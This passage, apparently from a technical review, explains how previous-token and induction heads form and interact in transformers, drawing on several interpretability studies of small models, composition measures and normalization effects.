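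Matching a token with its own record takes little key width because one matrix works for the entire vocabulary. Storing an arbitrary partner for every token takes much more. Adler proves, for a simplified model of attention, that it requires a total key width on the order of $m \log m / d_{\text{model}}$ for $m$ tokens. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 700 dimensions for 50,000 tokens in a 768-dimensional stream, or eleven times the width of one GPT-2 head.

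Real embeddings are harder to tell apart than random ones because they cluster by meaning. Singular and plural forms of a word, or the same word with and without a capital letter, tend to have similar embeddings. Elhage and colleagues also found that the embeddings of large models mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions. A random OV matrix preserves these similarities in the records. If two embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their records in 64 dimensions will have a similarity of about 0.8, give or take 0.05. At the multiplier of 12.8, a true match then outweighs the similar token by only 13 to 1, and reaching 99 to 1 would require a multiplier of 23.

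Training can improve on a random matrix by giving more weight to directions in which similar tokens differ. But with only 64 dimensions, separating one group of similar tokens leaves less room for separating others. Some confusion between similar tokens may even be useful. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads in larger models that continue a pattern when its second occurrence only resembles the first, and matching similar tokens is one way to produce that behaviour.

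Adler's experiment with GPT-2 embeddings gives a rough idea of how much real tokens interfere with each other. The model had to store an arbitrary partner for each of the 6,144 most frequent tokens. Models with a single wide head either failed completely or stalled at about 81% accuracy, however wide the head was. Splitting the same width among several heads brought accuracy close to 100%. An induction head doesn't have to store arbitrary partners, so the result probably overstates how difficult its task is.

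### When the attention is not exact

A trained head rarely puts all its attention on the previous token, so its output is a weighted mixture of several written vectors. Suppose a head always puts 70% of its attention on the previous token, 20% on the current one and 10% on the token two back. In the sequence "A B C", the record of A then has strength 0.2 at A itself, 0.7 at B and 0.1 at C. A later query for A still matches B best, but B's lead over A is 0.5 instead of the 1 that perfect attention would give, so the induction head has to double its multiplier to compensate. If the head gives equal weight to the previous token and the one before it, the token after "A B" gets the same record as the token after "B A", which is the same problem that a plain copy has.

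Attention that leaks over many tokens does much less harm. The one-back head that Singh and colleagues trained put about 54% of its attention on the previous token on 48-token sequences, which leaves about 1% for each of the others. If those tokens are all different, their records point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. Their sum has a length of about 0.07, and its overlap with any particular record is typically below 0.01. However, a token that occurs ten times in the context would contribute about 10% in one direction.

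### What can happen before a later head reads the record

Most current transformers normalize the stream before each attention layer, which means, apart from details, dividing the vector at each position by its length. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out that this makes separate subspaces interfere. Even if a later head reads only the directions that hold the record, what it receives is

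$$\frac{W_{OV}\,e_{t_{i-1}}}{\left|\,e_{t_i} + p_i + W_{OV}\,(e_{t_{i-1}} + p_{i-1})\,\right|}$$

so the strength of the record depends on everything else at that position. Take a record of length 1 that is perpendicular to the current token's embedding, and leave position out. If the embedding also has length 1, the head receives the record at a strength of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. If the embedding has length 2, the strength is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. The score for a match is then 37% lower, although the current token has nothing to do with whether the previous one matches.

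Elhage and colleagues fold the linear part of normalization into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a variable rescaling. For the query, this rescaling is mostly harmless, because it multiplies all of a position's scores by the same factor and so only makes the softmax sharper or flatter. But each key has its own factor, which can change which position scores highest. A key with an overlap of 0.5 outscores the true match, which has an overlap of 1, only if its factor is more than twice as large, while a key with an overlap of 0.8 needs a factor just over 1.25 times as large.

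Menary and colleagues prove that normalization leaves the subspaces independent only if each kind of information has a constant length and the subspaces are perpendicular to each other. Their example is the induction circuit, which they divide into subspaces for position, token, previous token and predicted next token. In models trained to add numbers, they estimated that 90% of the vectors had lengths within 20% of the typical value. When they varied the lengths by up to 10%, attention jumped to a different token in about 1% of cases. If language models have a similar spread, the ratio between two keys' factors could be as high as $1.2/0.8 = 1.5$, which is enough to let a very similar token outscore the correct one, but not an unrelated token.

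Later layers can also erase a record. If a head attends to the current position and its OV matrix is $-P$, where $P$ projects onto the record's subspace, the head subtracts the record from the stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this "memory management" in trained models. Some heads that attended mainly to the current token had OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, so they wrote back the negative of what they read. Some MLP neurons had output weights that pointed against their input weights.

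Later layers can drown out the record even if they don't target it. Suppose 50 later components each add a vector of length 1 in a random direction of a 768-dimensional stream. They add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50/768} \approx 0.26$ to every score, on top of the chance overlaps of 1/8. Among 1,024 positions, the highest-scoring wrong one would then reach about 0.9, almost as high as a true match. A record that must last through many layers therefore needs either a larger length or a subspace that other components mostly don't write to. The stream has some room for such a subspace, since the embeddings are concentrated in a small part of it and each head writes to only 64 or so dimensions.

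### Copying positions instead of tokens

If the stream contains positional embeddings, a model can do induction without a previous-token head. An earlier head copies a position instead of a token, and the induction head uses that position to calculate where to attend. Elhage and colleagues call this pointer arithmetic, because the stored position works like a pointer to a place in a computer's memory.

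Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set out the two methods step by step:

| | Recording the token | Recording the position |
|---|---|---|
| The first head attends to | the previous token | an earlier copy of the current token |
| It writes | that token's identity | that copy's position |
| The induction head uses the record in | its keys | its query |
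| It attends where | the recorded token equals the current token | the position is one after the recorded position |

In "A B C A", the first head matches the last A with the A at position 1. Its OV matrix ignores $e_A$, which the last position already has, and writes a remapped version of $p_1$. The induction head builds its query from this record. With sinusoidal embeddings, the rotation $M$ that steps back one position has an inverse, $M^\top$, which steps forward. Once the query matrix has undone the remapping, it can apply this inverse, and the score becomes

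$$(M^\top p_1)\cdot p_j = p_2 \cdot p_j$$

This is largest at $j = 2$, where the head attends to B and copies it. The induction head uses Q-composition here because its query depends on what the earlier head wrote.

The last A also matches itself, so the first head may split its attention between positions 1 and 4. Stepping forward from position 4 leads to position 5, which the causal mask hides. If the position vectors are perpendicular, the split only halves the strength of the pointer to position 2. With sinusoidal vectors, $p_5$ also resembles $p_4$, so some attention goes to the current token.

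Positions are easier to record than tokens in that GPT-2 has only 1,024 of them, but recording them is more sensitive to repetition. If A has occurred ten times before, the first head spreads its attention over ten copies and writes the average of their positions, so each correct destination gets only a tenth of the score. When the record is a token, every position after an earlier A has its own complete record and gets the full score.

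Olsson and colleagues report evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2. Their own models can't use it, and neither can Elhage and colleagues' models or models with rotary position embeddings, because the residual stream in these models has no positional vector for the OV matrix to copy.

A model of this kind could in principle reconstruct positions in its first layer and copy them in a later one. For example, a head that attends evenly to everything gives the start token a weight of $1/(i+1)$ at position $i$, so the position can be computed from the weight. But around position 1,000, the weight changes by only about one millionth per step, which is too little to serve as a practical pointer to the next token.

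Q-composition alone does not show that a model copies positions, because the query may instead contain a record of a neighbouring token. In the masked diffusion models of *Induction in Both Directions*, the induction head matches such a record in the query against the same kind of record in the keys.

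## Small models trained on artificial sequences

To find out whether gradient descent builds anything like the constructions above, researchers train small transformers on artificial sequences. Because they generate the sequences themselves, they know exactly what the model has to learn, and because the model is small, they can examine all of its weights.

### Reading a trained model through its embeddings

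In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer with two attention-only layers of one head each. Its vocabulary has 32 tokens, and it has 32 positions. Each training sequence has eight pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then a repeat of one of the items. The model has to output that item's label. All 16 tokens in the pairs are different, and every sequence has new pairings, so the model can't store the answers in its weights. The 17 tokens start at a random point among the 32 positions, so nearly every position sometimes holds a label, and the model has to learn where the matching item is for each of these positions. Training took 300 steps of 512 sequences each.

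The first head's QK matrix has about 4.2 million entries, because the stream and the head both have 2,048 dimensions. But the head's input is always the sum of one token embedding and one positional embedding, so only 64 vectors matter. Muşat and colleagues multiplied the matrix by these vectors on both sides. With the token embeddings as the columns of $E$ and the positional embeddings as the columns of $P$, the result is a 64 × 64 table with four blocks:

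$$\begin{pmatrix} E^\top W_{QK} E & E^\top W_{QK} P \\ P^\top W_{QK} E & P^\top W_{QK} P \end{pmatrix}$$

The blocks correspond to the four terms of the attention score, so the table describes the head's attention completely. In the trained model, the largest entries lie just below the diagonal of the position-position block. These entries are the scores $p_i^\top W_{QK}\, p_{i-1}$ from each position to the one before it, so training produced the lookup table of neighbouring positions.

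The same change of coordinates works for the second layer and the output, because the two heads can put only a limited set of vectors into the stream. With a prime for the second head's matrices, there are four subspaces:

| Vectors that span it | What they stand for |
|---|---|
| $e_a,\ p_i$ | the current token and its position |
| $W_{OV}\,e_a,\ W_{OV}\,p_i$ | what the first head copied |
| $W'_{OV}\,e_a,\ W'_{OV}\,p_i$ | the token that the second head attended to, and its position |
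| $W'_{OV}W_{OV}\,e_a,\ W'_{OV}W_{OV}\,p_i$ | the first head's record at that token |

The second head reads from the first two subspaces. Its largest scores are on the diagonal, $e_a^\top W'_{QK} W_{OV}\, e_a$, where the current token is paired with a record of the same token. The output matrix then mostly turns $W'_{OV}\,e_a$ into a high logit for token $a$. Muşat and colleagues froze no part of this model, so ordinary training produced all three parts of the textbook circuit.

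However, the model had plenty of room to keep the four subspaces separate, since they need at most 256 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions. Two random vectors in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. GPT-2 small, by contrast, has to fit about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions into 768 dimensions. The tokens in the experiment are also equally frequent and meaningless, so nothing pushes any of them towards similar embeddings. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the algorithm that gradient descent finds, but weak evidence about how neatly a model with less spare room would store it.

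### Nineteen numbers, three of which grow

To explain where the structure comes from, Muşat and colleagues analysed a second model that differs from the first to make the mathematics tractable. Items, labels and positions are random $D$-dimensional vectors, new in every sequence. Each layer appends its output to the stream instead of adding it, so different kinds of information cannot overlap. Each head has one merged matrix for queries and keys, and no value or output matrix. All weights start at zero.

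Position is also encoded differently. Each item has a random positional vector $p$, and its label has $Sp$, where $S$ is a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of the vector. The query has no positional vector. A head at a label therefore attends to the item whose vector $S$ relates to the label's own, instead of counting one position back. The vectors of different pairs are unrelated, so no neighbouring position competes with the right one. This removes most of the difficulty of making a head attend exactly one step back.

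The model has $28D^2$ weights, or 7,168 for $D = 16$. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can move them in only 19 independent directions. The argument rests on symmetry. If one rotates all the items and labels in the data together, the new data are exactly as likely as the old, so the average gradient must stay the same. A matrix that stays the same under every rotation is a multiple of the identity. For positions, the data allow one more option, $S$. Blocks that would connect a token with a position must be zero, because flipping the sign of all the token vectors would flip the sign of such a block. The first layer's matrix can therefore only take the form

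$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha_1 I & 0 \\ 0 & \alpha_2 I + \alpha_3 S \end{pmatrix}$$

with three adjustable numbers. The second layer has 12 and the output has four.

In experiments, three of the 19 numbers ended up much larger than the rest. The first, $\alpha_3$ (called $\alpha$ from here on), makes each label attend to its own item. The second, $\beta$, makes the query attend to the label whose record matches it, and the third, $\gamma$, outputs that label. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the loss followed almost the same curve, perhaps falling slightly earlier.

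The reduction to 19 assumes that the data has no preferred directions, that training starts from exactly zero, and that the average is taken over unlimited data. Text doesn't meet the first assumption, because some tokens are common and some resemble each other. The finding that three components matter most depends less on these assumptions, since the same three dominate in the standard transformer, which meets none of them exactly.

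### Why the previous-token part comes last

One might expect the model to learn the first layer first, since the second layer depends on it. Muşat and colleagues prove the opposite for the three-number model. They assume that all the vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, that the query always repeats the last item, and that no position attends to itself. With $N$ pairs, the attention that the last label gives to its item, and the attention that the query gives to that label, are

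$$a = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2}, \qquad\qquad a' = \frac{e^{\beta a}}{e^{\beta a} + 2N - 1}$$

At the start, both heads attend evenly to everything, so the second head outputs the average of all the items and labels. The right label makes up $1/2N$ of that average. Passing on some of the average is already better than predicting zero, so $\gamma$ grows first, at a rate proportional to $1/N$.

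Once $\gamma$ is in place, it helps for the query to attend to the right label. Even an untrained first head gives that label a faint record of its item, of strength about $1/2N$, which is enough for $\beta$ to start growing. But a small change in one score also shifts the query's attention by only about $1/2N$ times as much, so $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $1/N^2$.

The growth of $\alpha$ depends directly on $\beta$:

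$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \beta\;\frac{2N-2}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2}\;\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

While the matching weight $\beta$ is near zero, a sharper record of the previous token barely affects the output, so the previous-token weight $\alpha$ hardly changes. For large $N$ the fraction is close to 1, and integrating gives $\alpha \approx \beta^2/2$. This means $\alpha$ is only about 1/8 when $\beta$ reaches 1/2, and the two weights don't grow at the same rate until $\beta$ reaches 1.

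Muşat and colleagues define a weight as having emerged when it reaches 1/2. $\gamma$ emerges after a time proportional to $N$, and $\beta$ and then $\alpha$ emerge after times proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the number of pairs in the context therefore roughly quadruples the training time. Their measurements for different $N$ follow the quadratic curve, although they lowered the threshold for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1 to separate the two more clearly.

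A weight of 1/2 is much too small for a working previous-token head. With eight pairs, it raises the last label's attention to its item from 6.7% to 10.5%, and reaching 99% would take $\alpha \approx 7.2$. The theorem therefore describes only how long the circuit takes to start forming, and doesn't cover the time its attention needs to become sharp.

### Trigger tokens in scrambled Shakespeare

Two years earlier, Bietti and colleagues had observed the same order on sequences that look more like text. They generated each 256-character sequence by choosing each character according to how often it follows the previous one in Shakespeare's plays. The exceptions are a few "trigger" characters. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same output character, which the researchers picked at random for that sequence. If "a" is a trigger and its output is "q", every "a" in that sequence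 is followed by "q". The model can't predict the first "q", but it can predict all later ones by looking back.

An ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer and MLPs predicted these later outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%, which it may have done by picking out characters that were unusually common in the sequence, since an output character occurs every time its trigger does.

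The second head, the induction head, searched for earlier occurrences of only the trigger characters when the triggers were fixed, but of every repeated character when they varied. The first head attended to the previous token in both cases. A previous-token head can thus keep general-purpose records even when the head that reads them handles only a few tokens.

To follow the weights during training, Bietti and colleagues switched to their simplified transformer. They froze all the embeddings, the first head's value and output matrices, and the second head's value matrix at random values. They trained only one merged query-key matrix per head, the second head's output matrix, and a linear layer that can store ordinary character statistics.

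Each of the trained attention matrices has an ideal form, which is a list of pairs of vectors that it should associate. The recall probe measures what share of the pairs a matrix $W$ has learned. For a list $\mathcal{M}$ of pairs $(i,j)$, with vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$, it is

$$R(W) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j'}\; v_{j'}^\top W u_i = j\Big]$$

For the previous-token head, the pairs are neighbouring positions, with $u = p_{t-1}$ and $v = p_t$. For each key position, the probe checks whether the query position right after it gives the highest score.

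Recall is a lenient measure because it depends only on which score is highest, not on the size of the lead. If each correct entry in a lookup table scores exactly 1 higher than the others, which are all equal, recall is 100%. But a head using that table to choose among 256 positions would put only about 1% of its attention on the previous token. The probe can therefore show when a matrix has learned the right associations, but we need the attention pattern to tell whether the head can use them.

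### What has to be learned before what

In one set of experiments, Bietti and colleagues removed the linear layer, trained only on the predictable outputs, and froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. Training the two query-key matrices did not help until the second head's output matrix had learned to turn a copied character into the right logit. That matrix could learn by itself while attention was still uniform, because even an average over the whole context contains a usable signal: the correct output is always in the context, whereas any other character may not be.

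When one of the two query-key matrices was frozen and the other trained, the induction head's was easier to learn than the previous-token head's. Training both together worked better still. Bietti and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, three gradient steps can build the circuit if they update the output matrix, then the induction head's matrix, then the previous-token head's. Their proof fixes this order in advance, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' analysis all three weights train at once and the gradients determine the order.

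The previous-token matrix's recall rose much sooner for the first 64 positions than for later ones, and its entries for late positions were still weaker after training. Bietti and colleagues' explanation is that the induction head can predict the output after a trigger by finding just one earlier occurrence, and the first occurrence usually comes early in the sequence. Records at late positions therefore seldom affect the prediction, so they produce little gradient.

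Their calculation of the first gradient step gives another reason. The update for position $t$ is proportional to the probability that the trigger is at $t-1$, divided by $t$. The division by $t$ arises because uniform attention at position $t$ is spread over $t$ tokens, so changing one score shifts only about $1/t$ of the attention. Even if triggers were equally likely everywhere, the update for position 200 would be a tenth the size of the update for position 20. A lookup table has this problem, whereas a single rotation shared by all positions would improve at position 200 whenever it improved at position 20.

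These results probably aren't an artifact of freezing so much of the model, since the probe results developed in much the same way when Bietti and colleagues added layer normalization and an MLP and trained every parameter, including the embeddings. Adding heads made a bigger difference. In a version with four heads per layer, one first-layer head accounted for most of the previous-token behaviour, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour.

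Changing the training data mainly affected parts of the circuit other than the previous-token matrix. Using only one trigger, or only rare ones, slowed the output matrix's learning. When Bietti and colleagues drew the output characters from the statistics of Shakespeare's text instead of uniformly, the induction head's matrix and the output matrix learned their associations less well, but the previous-token matrix reached about the same recall.

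### A single position that looks back

The smallest of these models comes from a January 2026 blog post, *Sparse attention 4*. Liu trained one attention layer to output the third token of a four-token sequence, such as C in A B C D. The vocabulary has 30 tokens and the embeddings have two dimensions. The model failed without positional embeddings but learned an approximate solution with them.

During training, the positional vector of the third position moved in the opposite direction from the other three. Its component along $(1,1)$ is negative, and theirs are positive. The learned QK matrix gives $s^\top W_{QK}\, s \approx -1.1$ for $s = (1,1)$, so two positions with the same sign get a lower score and two with opposite signs get a higher one. The last position is positive, so it attends most to the third, the only negative one.

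This trick works because only the last position has to look back. If every position had to attend to its predecessor, the signs would have to alternate, and the fourth position would then score the third and the first equally. Liu's head has learned to attend to position three rather than to attend one back, but both rules give the same result on this task. In Muşat and colleagues' standard transformer, the random starting points force the head to learn the general rule, at least for its 32 positions.

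Liu's model also shows that attending to the right token can be easier than recording which token it is. In two dimensions, 30 tokens have to fit on a circle, 12 degrees apart. With 100 tokens and a high learning rate, the positional vectors still separated, but the token embeddings kept jumping past each other on the circle, which caused spikes in the loss. Larger vocabularies and longer contexts made the solution less accurate, and more embedding dimensions made it more accurate.

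### Ordinary architectures on random vectors

Gonon and colleagues train small versions of Llama 3 and GPT-2 on artificial data, keeping the standard architecture, including MLPs and normalization. Each layer has nine heads. In their task, Gaussian Match-and-Copy, the context consists of random vectors, and the query is a vector that correlates with one of them. The main experiment uses eight 16-dimensional context vectors and a correlation of 0.69. The target output is a fixed linear transformation of the vector that follows the match, with a little noise added. The query and all the context vectors have the same distribution, so the model can find the match only by comparing the context vectors with the query.

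The loss stayed flat, then dropped sharply and levelled off. At step 120, before the drop, no head stood out. By step 200, heads in the first layer had high previous-token scores and heads in the second layer had high induction scores, with the highest close to 1. Attention averaged over all nine first-layer heads was still concentrated on the previous position, so several of them must have been attending there. Gonon and colleagues also varied the number of layers, and tried contexts of up to 1,024 vectors and vectors of up to 1,024 dimensions. The change came later and more gradually on harder versions of the task, but every model that solved the task had both kinds of head.

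The formulas for $a$ and $a'$ suggest how the two scores can rise together here even though the previous-token part was found to come last. With eight pairs and a matching weight that is already large, $\beta = 5$, the query gives the right label only 8.5% of its attention when $\alpha = 0$, barely more than the 6.3% of uniform attention. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 increases the label's attention to its item from 7% to 91%, and the query's attention to the label from 8.5% to 87%. The induction head may have learned what to match well before its attention pattern shows it, because there is hardly anything to match until the previous-token head sharpens. A probe of the weights can detect this earlier learning, which a score computed from attention patterns would miss.

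Gonon and colleagues also tested whether the circuit depends on Gaussian data. They took a trained model, retrained only the layers that convert inputs and outputs on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and froze the rest. The model receives two images with arbitrary labels, then one of the images again, and has to output that image's label. It reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a model trained from scratch needed. The frozen heads had never processed an image, so what they learned must be fairly general, although the retrained input layer could adapt the images to suit them.

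Their mathematical analysis is less relevant here because it builds in a perfect previous-token head by hand and studies only how the induction head learns to select the match.

### Finding the circuit by elimination

Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues extended their symmetry argument in July 2026. The new version covers a family of tasks, and models with any number of layers and heads. It also brings back real positions, using sinusoidal embeddings, so a previous-token head has to use the matrix $M$ that steps back one position.

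In their main experiment, some tokens have a permanent partner that the model can memorize. Other tokens are "rare", and get new random embeddings in every batch to prevent memorization. A two-layer model with one head per layer sees four pairs and a query. The theory allows its weights 28 directions, and only four of them grew noticeably during training. Three form the induction circuit, and the fourth maps a token straight to its memorized partner. Musat and colleagues then deleted everything except a chosen few of these directions and measured accuracy on pairs found only in the context and on pairs found only in memory:

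| Directions kept | Pairs in context | Pairs in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trained model | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Step back, match and output | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Match and output | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Step back and output | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Step back and match | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Memorized partners | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Without the direction that steps back one position, accuracy on pairs in the context falls from 0.75 to 0.03. This is more direct evidence than a plot of large weights, because it shows that accuracy depends on this direction and that the 24 directions that barely grew contribute almost nothing.

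The memorized route also affects when a previous-token head forms. The model learns it first, and wherever it already gives the right answer, there is little error left from which the induction circuit could learn. Musat and colleagues show that the circuit's gradient shrinks by the factor

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of queries with rare tokens and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining queries in which a token has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the gradient drops to 19% of its original size. Repetition has the opposite effect. In a long context, showing the relevant pair $b$ times multiplies the gradient by about $b$.

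A three-layer model can form the circuit in three ways. The previous-token head can sit in the first layer with the induction head in the second or third, or in the second layer with the induction head in the third. Musat and colleagues ran several thousand models that differed in the initial strength of two matching directions, and all three arrangements occurred. The circuits helped or hindered one another during training, so the outcome depended on more than which one started out strongest. The layer where a previous-token head forms in a deeper model may therefore depend partly on chance differences in initialization.

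The same list of directions can also be searched to find circuits. Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer models on a two-step task. Given "B C A B A", for example, the model has to go from A to B and then from B to C. The theory allows 1,428 directions in such a model. The search projects the trained weights onto these directions, then repeatedly removes the one whose removal raises the loss least, stopping when the loss would exceed a set limit.

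| What remains | Accuracy, model 1 | Accuracy, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Directions that survive the search | 0.922 (7 directions) | 0.844 (5 directions) |
| The four that form the expected circuit | 0.594 | 0.719 |

In both models, the surviving direction in the first layer was the step back by one position. In model 1, the fourth layer compares two copied positions, one written by the previous-token head and the other by the head in the third layer. This model's circuit therefore uses the previous-token head's record of position, which induction by matching tokens doesn't need.

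Accuracy falls sharply without the surplus directions. Some of them extend the matching to other layers. The surplus direction in model 2 lowers the attention that a token in the second layer gives to copies of itself, much as Singh, Mishra and Raut's rotary heads used content to suppress the current token. So even under ideal conditions, training adds supporting directions to the theoretical circuit.

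In their idealized setup, Musat and colleagues use perpendicular embeddings, place every pair at a random offset, and fix each head's value and output matrices so that the head writes into its own subspace. They therefore know in advance where every record will be, and the search only has to identify which ones matter. In an ordinary model, the subspaces are also learned during training and can overlap, so projecting the model onto the predicted directions would describe only part of what it does.

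### When an MLP processes the pair

Most of these designs leave out the MLP between the two heads or don't examine its part in the circuit. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) kept an MLP in both layers and traced what it does. Their sequences come from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They draw a number of chains before training, each with ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, and generate each training sequence from one of them. The model predicts the next state in sequences of up to 256 states.

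With few chains, the model memorizes all the transition tables and uses the sequence to identify which chain produced it. With many chains, it estimates the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and averaging over what followed. In both cases, the first layer switches from attending broadly to attending to the previous state when the model starts to use pairs of neighbouring states.

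However, only the model with many chains also forms an induction head. In the memorizing model, the second layer pools information about pairs from the whole sequence, which helps identify the chain. Previous-token heads can therefore develop without an induction head that reads their output, so finding a previous-token head in a model doesn't show that the model does induction.

To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector passing along each connection between the model's components with its average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the prediction changed. In the model that does induction, the second head's queries, keys and values came mainly through the first layer's MLP. The previous-token head places its record next to the current state, the MLP processes the two together, and the induction head reads mostly the MLP's output.

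An induction head doesn't need this step, since attention-only models form induction heads without it. The step may be easy to learn here because ten states form only 100 possible pairs, few enough for an MLP to treat each one separately. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens forms 2.5 billion. If larger models pass even part of the record through an MLP, the product $W'_{QK} W_{OV}$ no longer captures the whole match between the two heads, because it covers only the direct path between them.

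## Small attention-only models trained on text

The detour through an MLP that Gibson and colleagues found can't occur in a model without MLPs. In a two-layer attention-only transformer, information about earlier tokens can reach the second layer only through a first-layer head. Apart from normalization, the product $W'_{QK} W_{OV}$ describes the whole path from the first-layer head's record to the second-layer head's keys. Several researchers have used this to study models trained on ordinary text. Such text is less regular than artificial sequences, and continuing a repeated sequence is only one of many ways to predict its next token.

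### A first-layer head that attends mostly one back

Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model has 12 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each, so its residual stream is as wide as GPT-2 small's. It has a context of 2,048 tokens and uses sinusoidal positional vectors only to compute the queries and keys.

The researchers plotted each head's attention on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two back. In these plots, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position:

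$$A_{ij}\,\lVert W_V x_j \rVert$$

They did this because heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing else in the context matches. This token's value vector is short, so the raw attention pattern overstates how much the token contributes to the head's output.

A head can attend to the previous token without taking part in induction. Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models also had a few heads that attended mainly by position, including one that attended to either the current token or the previous one. Those models had no later heads to use its output, so it could only influence the next-token prediction directly. To show that the two-layer model uses its previous-token head for induction, the researchers had to show that a second-layer head uses that head's output.

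### How strongly one head reads from another

They measured this from the weights alone, without running the model. For K-composition, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W'_{QK}\, W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W'_{QK} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is zero if the first head writes only in directions that the second head's keys ignore, and it grows as the two sets of directions overlap. For Q-composition, the transpose of $W'_{QK}$ takes the place of $W'_{QK}$, and for V-composition the second head's OV matrix does.

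Two unrelated heads still score above zero, because random directions overlap a little. In a stream with $d$ dimensions, the ratio for random matrices is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues subtract this chance level. Suppose instead that the first head writes in 64 directions with equal strength, and the second head's keys read exactly those directions, also with equal strength. Both matrices and their product then have a norm of $\sqrt{64} = 8$, so the ratio is $8/(8 \times 8) = 0.125$. The ratio can exceed 0.125 only if both heads weight some directions more heavily than others.

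The ratio measures how strong the connection is, but not what passes through it. Suppose the first head writes in only one of the 64 directions, which marks whether the previous token starts with a capital letter. Its OV matrix and the product then both have a norm of 1, and the ratio is $1/(8 \times 1) = 0.125$ again. A record of one property of the previous token therefore scores as high as a record of its full identity. Reversing the sign of $W_{OV}$ doesn't change the ratio either, although the induction head would then avoid the very positions it should attend to. (Causal scrubbing and the token-to-token matrix of the induction head are further tests of this second half of the circuit.)

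In Elhage and colleagues' original figure, the only strong connections between the two layers were K-composition between the previous-token head and some second-layer heads, which turned out to be the induction heads.

### A bug and a second source of keys

The figure was wrong, because the software behind it had a bug. When a product of matrices has low rank, a program can save time by multiplying the factors in a different cyclic order. This is legitimate for the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same for $AB$ and $BA$. The code used the same shortcut for the Frobenius norm, where it is not. For example, with

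$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the product $AB$ has a norm of 1, but $BA$ is zero.

With a prime again for the second head, the code should have computed the first of these norms, but it computed one of the other two:

$$\lVert W_Q'^\top W_K'\, W_O W_V \rVert_F, \qquad \lVert W_K'\, W_O W_V\, W_Q'^\top \rVert_F, \qquad \lVert W_V\, W_Q'^\top W_K'\, W_O \rVert_F$$

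The two wrong versions contain the factor $W_V W_Q'^\top$, which is large only if the first head's values and the second head's queries read the same directions of the residual stream. They should do so in an induction circuit, because the first head copies a token's identity and the second searches for that same identity. The faulty measure was therefore high for induction circuits and filtered out other kinds of composition.

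In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on another first-layer head, which attended to the last several tokens. The circuit in this model is therefore larger than the minimal pair of one previous-token head and one induction head. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that other two-layer models develop a head that attends somewhat further back than the previous token, presumably to let an induction head match more than one token.

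A separate experiment, unaffected by the bug, tested whether the second layer also copies the records into its output. The researchers froze all the attention patterns and found that the model gains little from paths through the OV matrices of both layers. The first layer's output therefore matters mostly for where the induction heads attend. These heads copy the embedding of the token they attend to and little of the record beside it, as the ideal circuit requires.

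### Separating positions from tokens

In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell examined a previous-token head in another two-layer model, which comes with TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models. Nanda published the model as *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*, a name that indicates a 512-dimensional stream and training on code and C4, a collection of web pages. The model has eight heads per layer, and its previous-token head is L0H3 (layer 0, head 3, both counted from zero).

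Unlike Elhage and colleagues' models, this one puts positional embeddings into the stream. According to *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, another of Farrell's posts, layer 0 appears to delete them, while one of its heads, L0H4, writes positional information of its own. All the heads in layer 0 read the stream before this happens, so L0H3 can still use the original embeddings, but a head in layer 1 could not.

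Farrell ran the model on random tokens in three ways: with only the positional embeddings, with only the token embeddings, and with both. The averaged scores at position 8, after softmax, divide the attention as follows:

| Input | Start token (position 0) | Previous token (position 7) | Positions 6 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | almost none | almost all | almost none |
| Tokens only | almost all | almost none | almost none |
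| Both | a large share | a large share | about 0.07 each |

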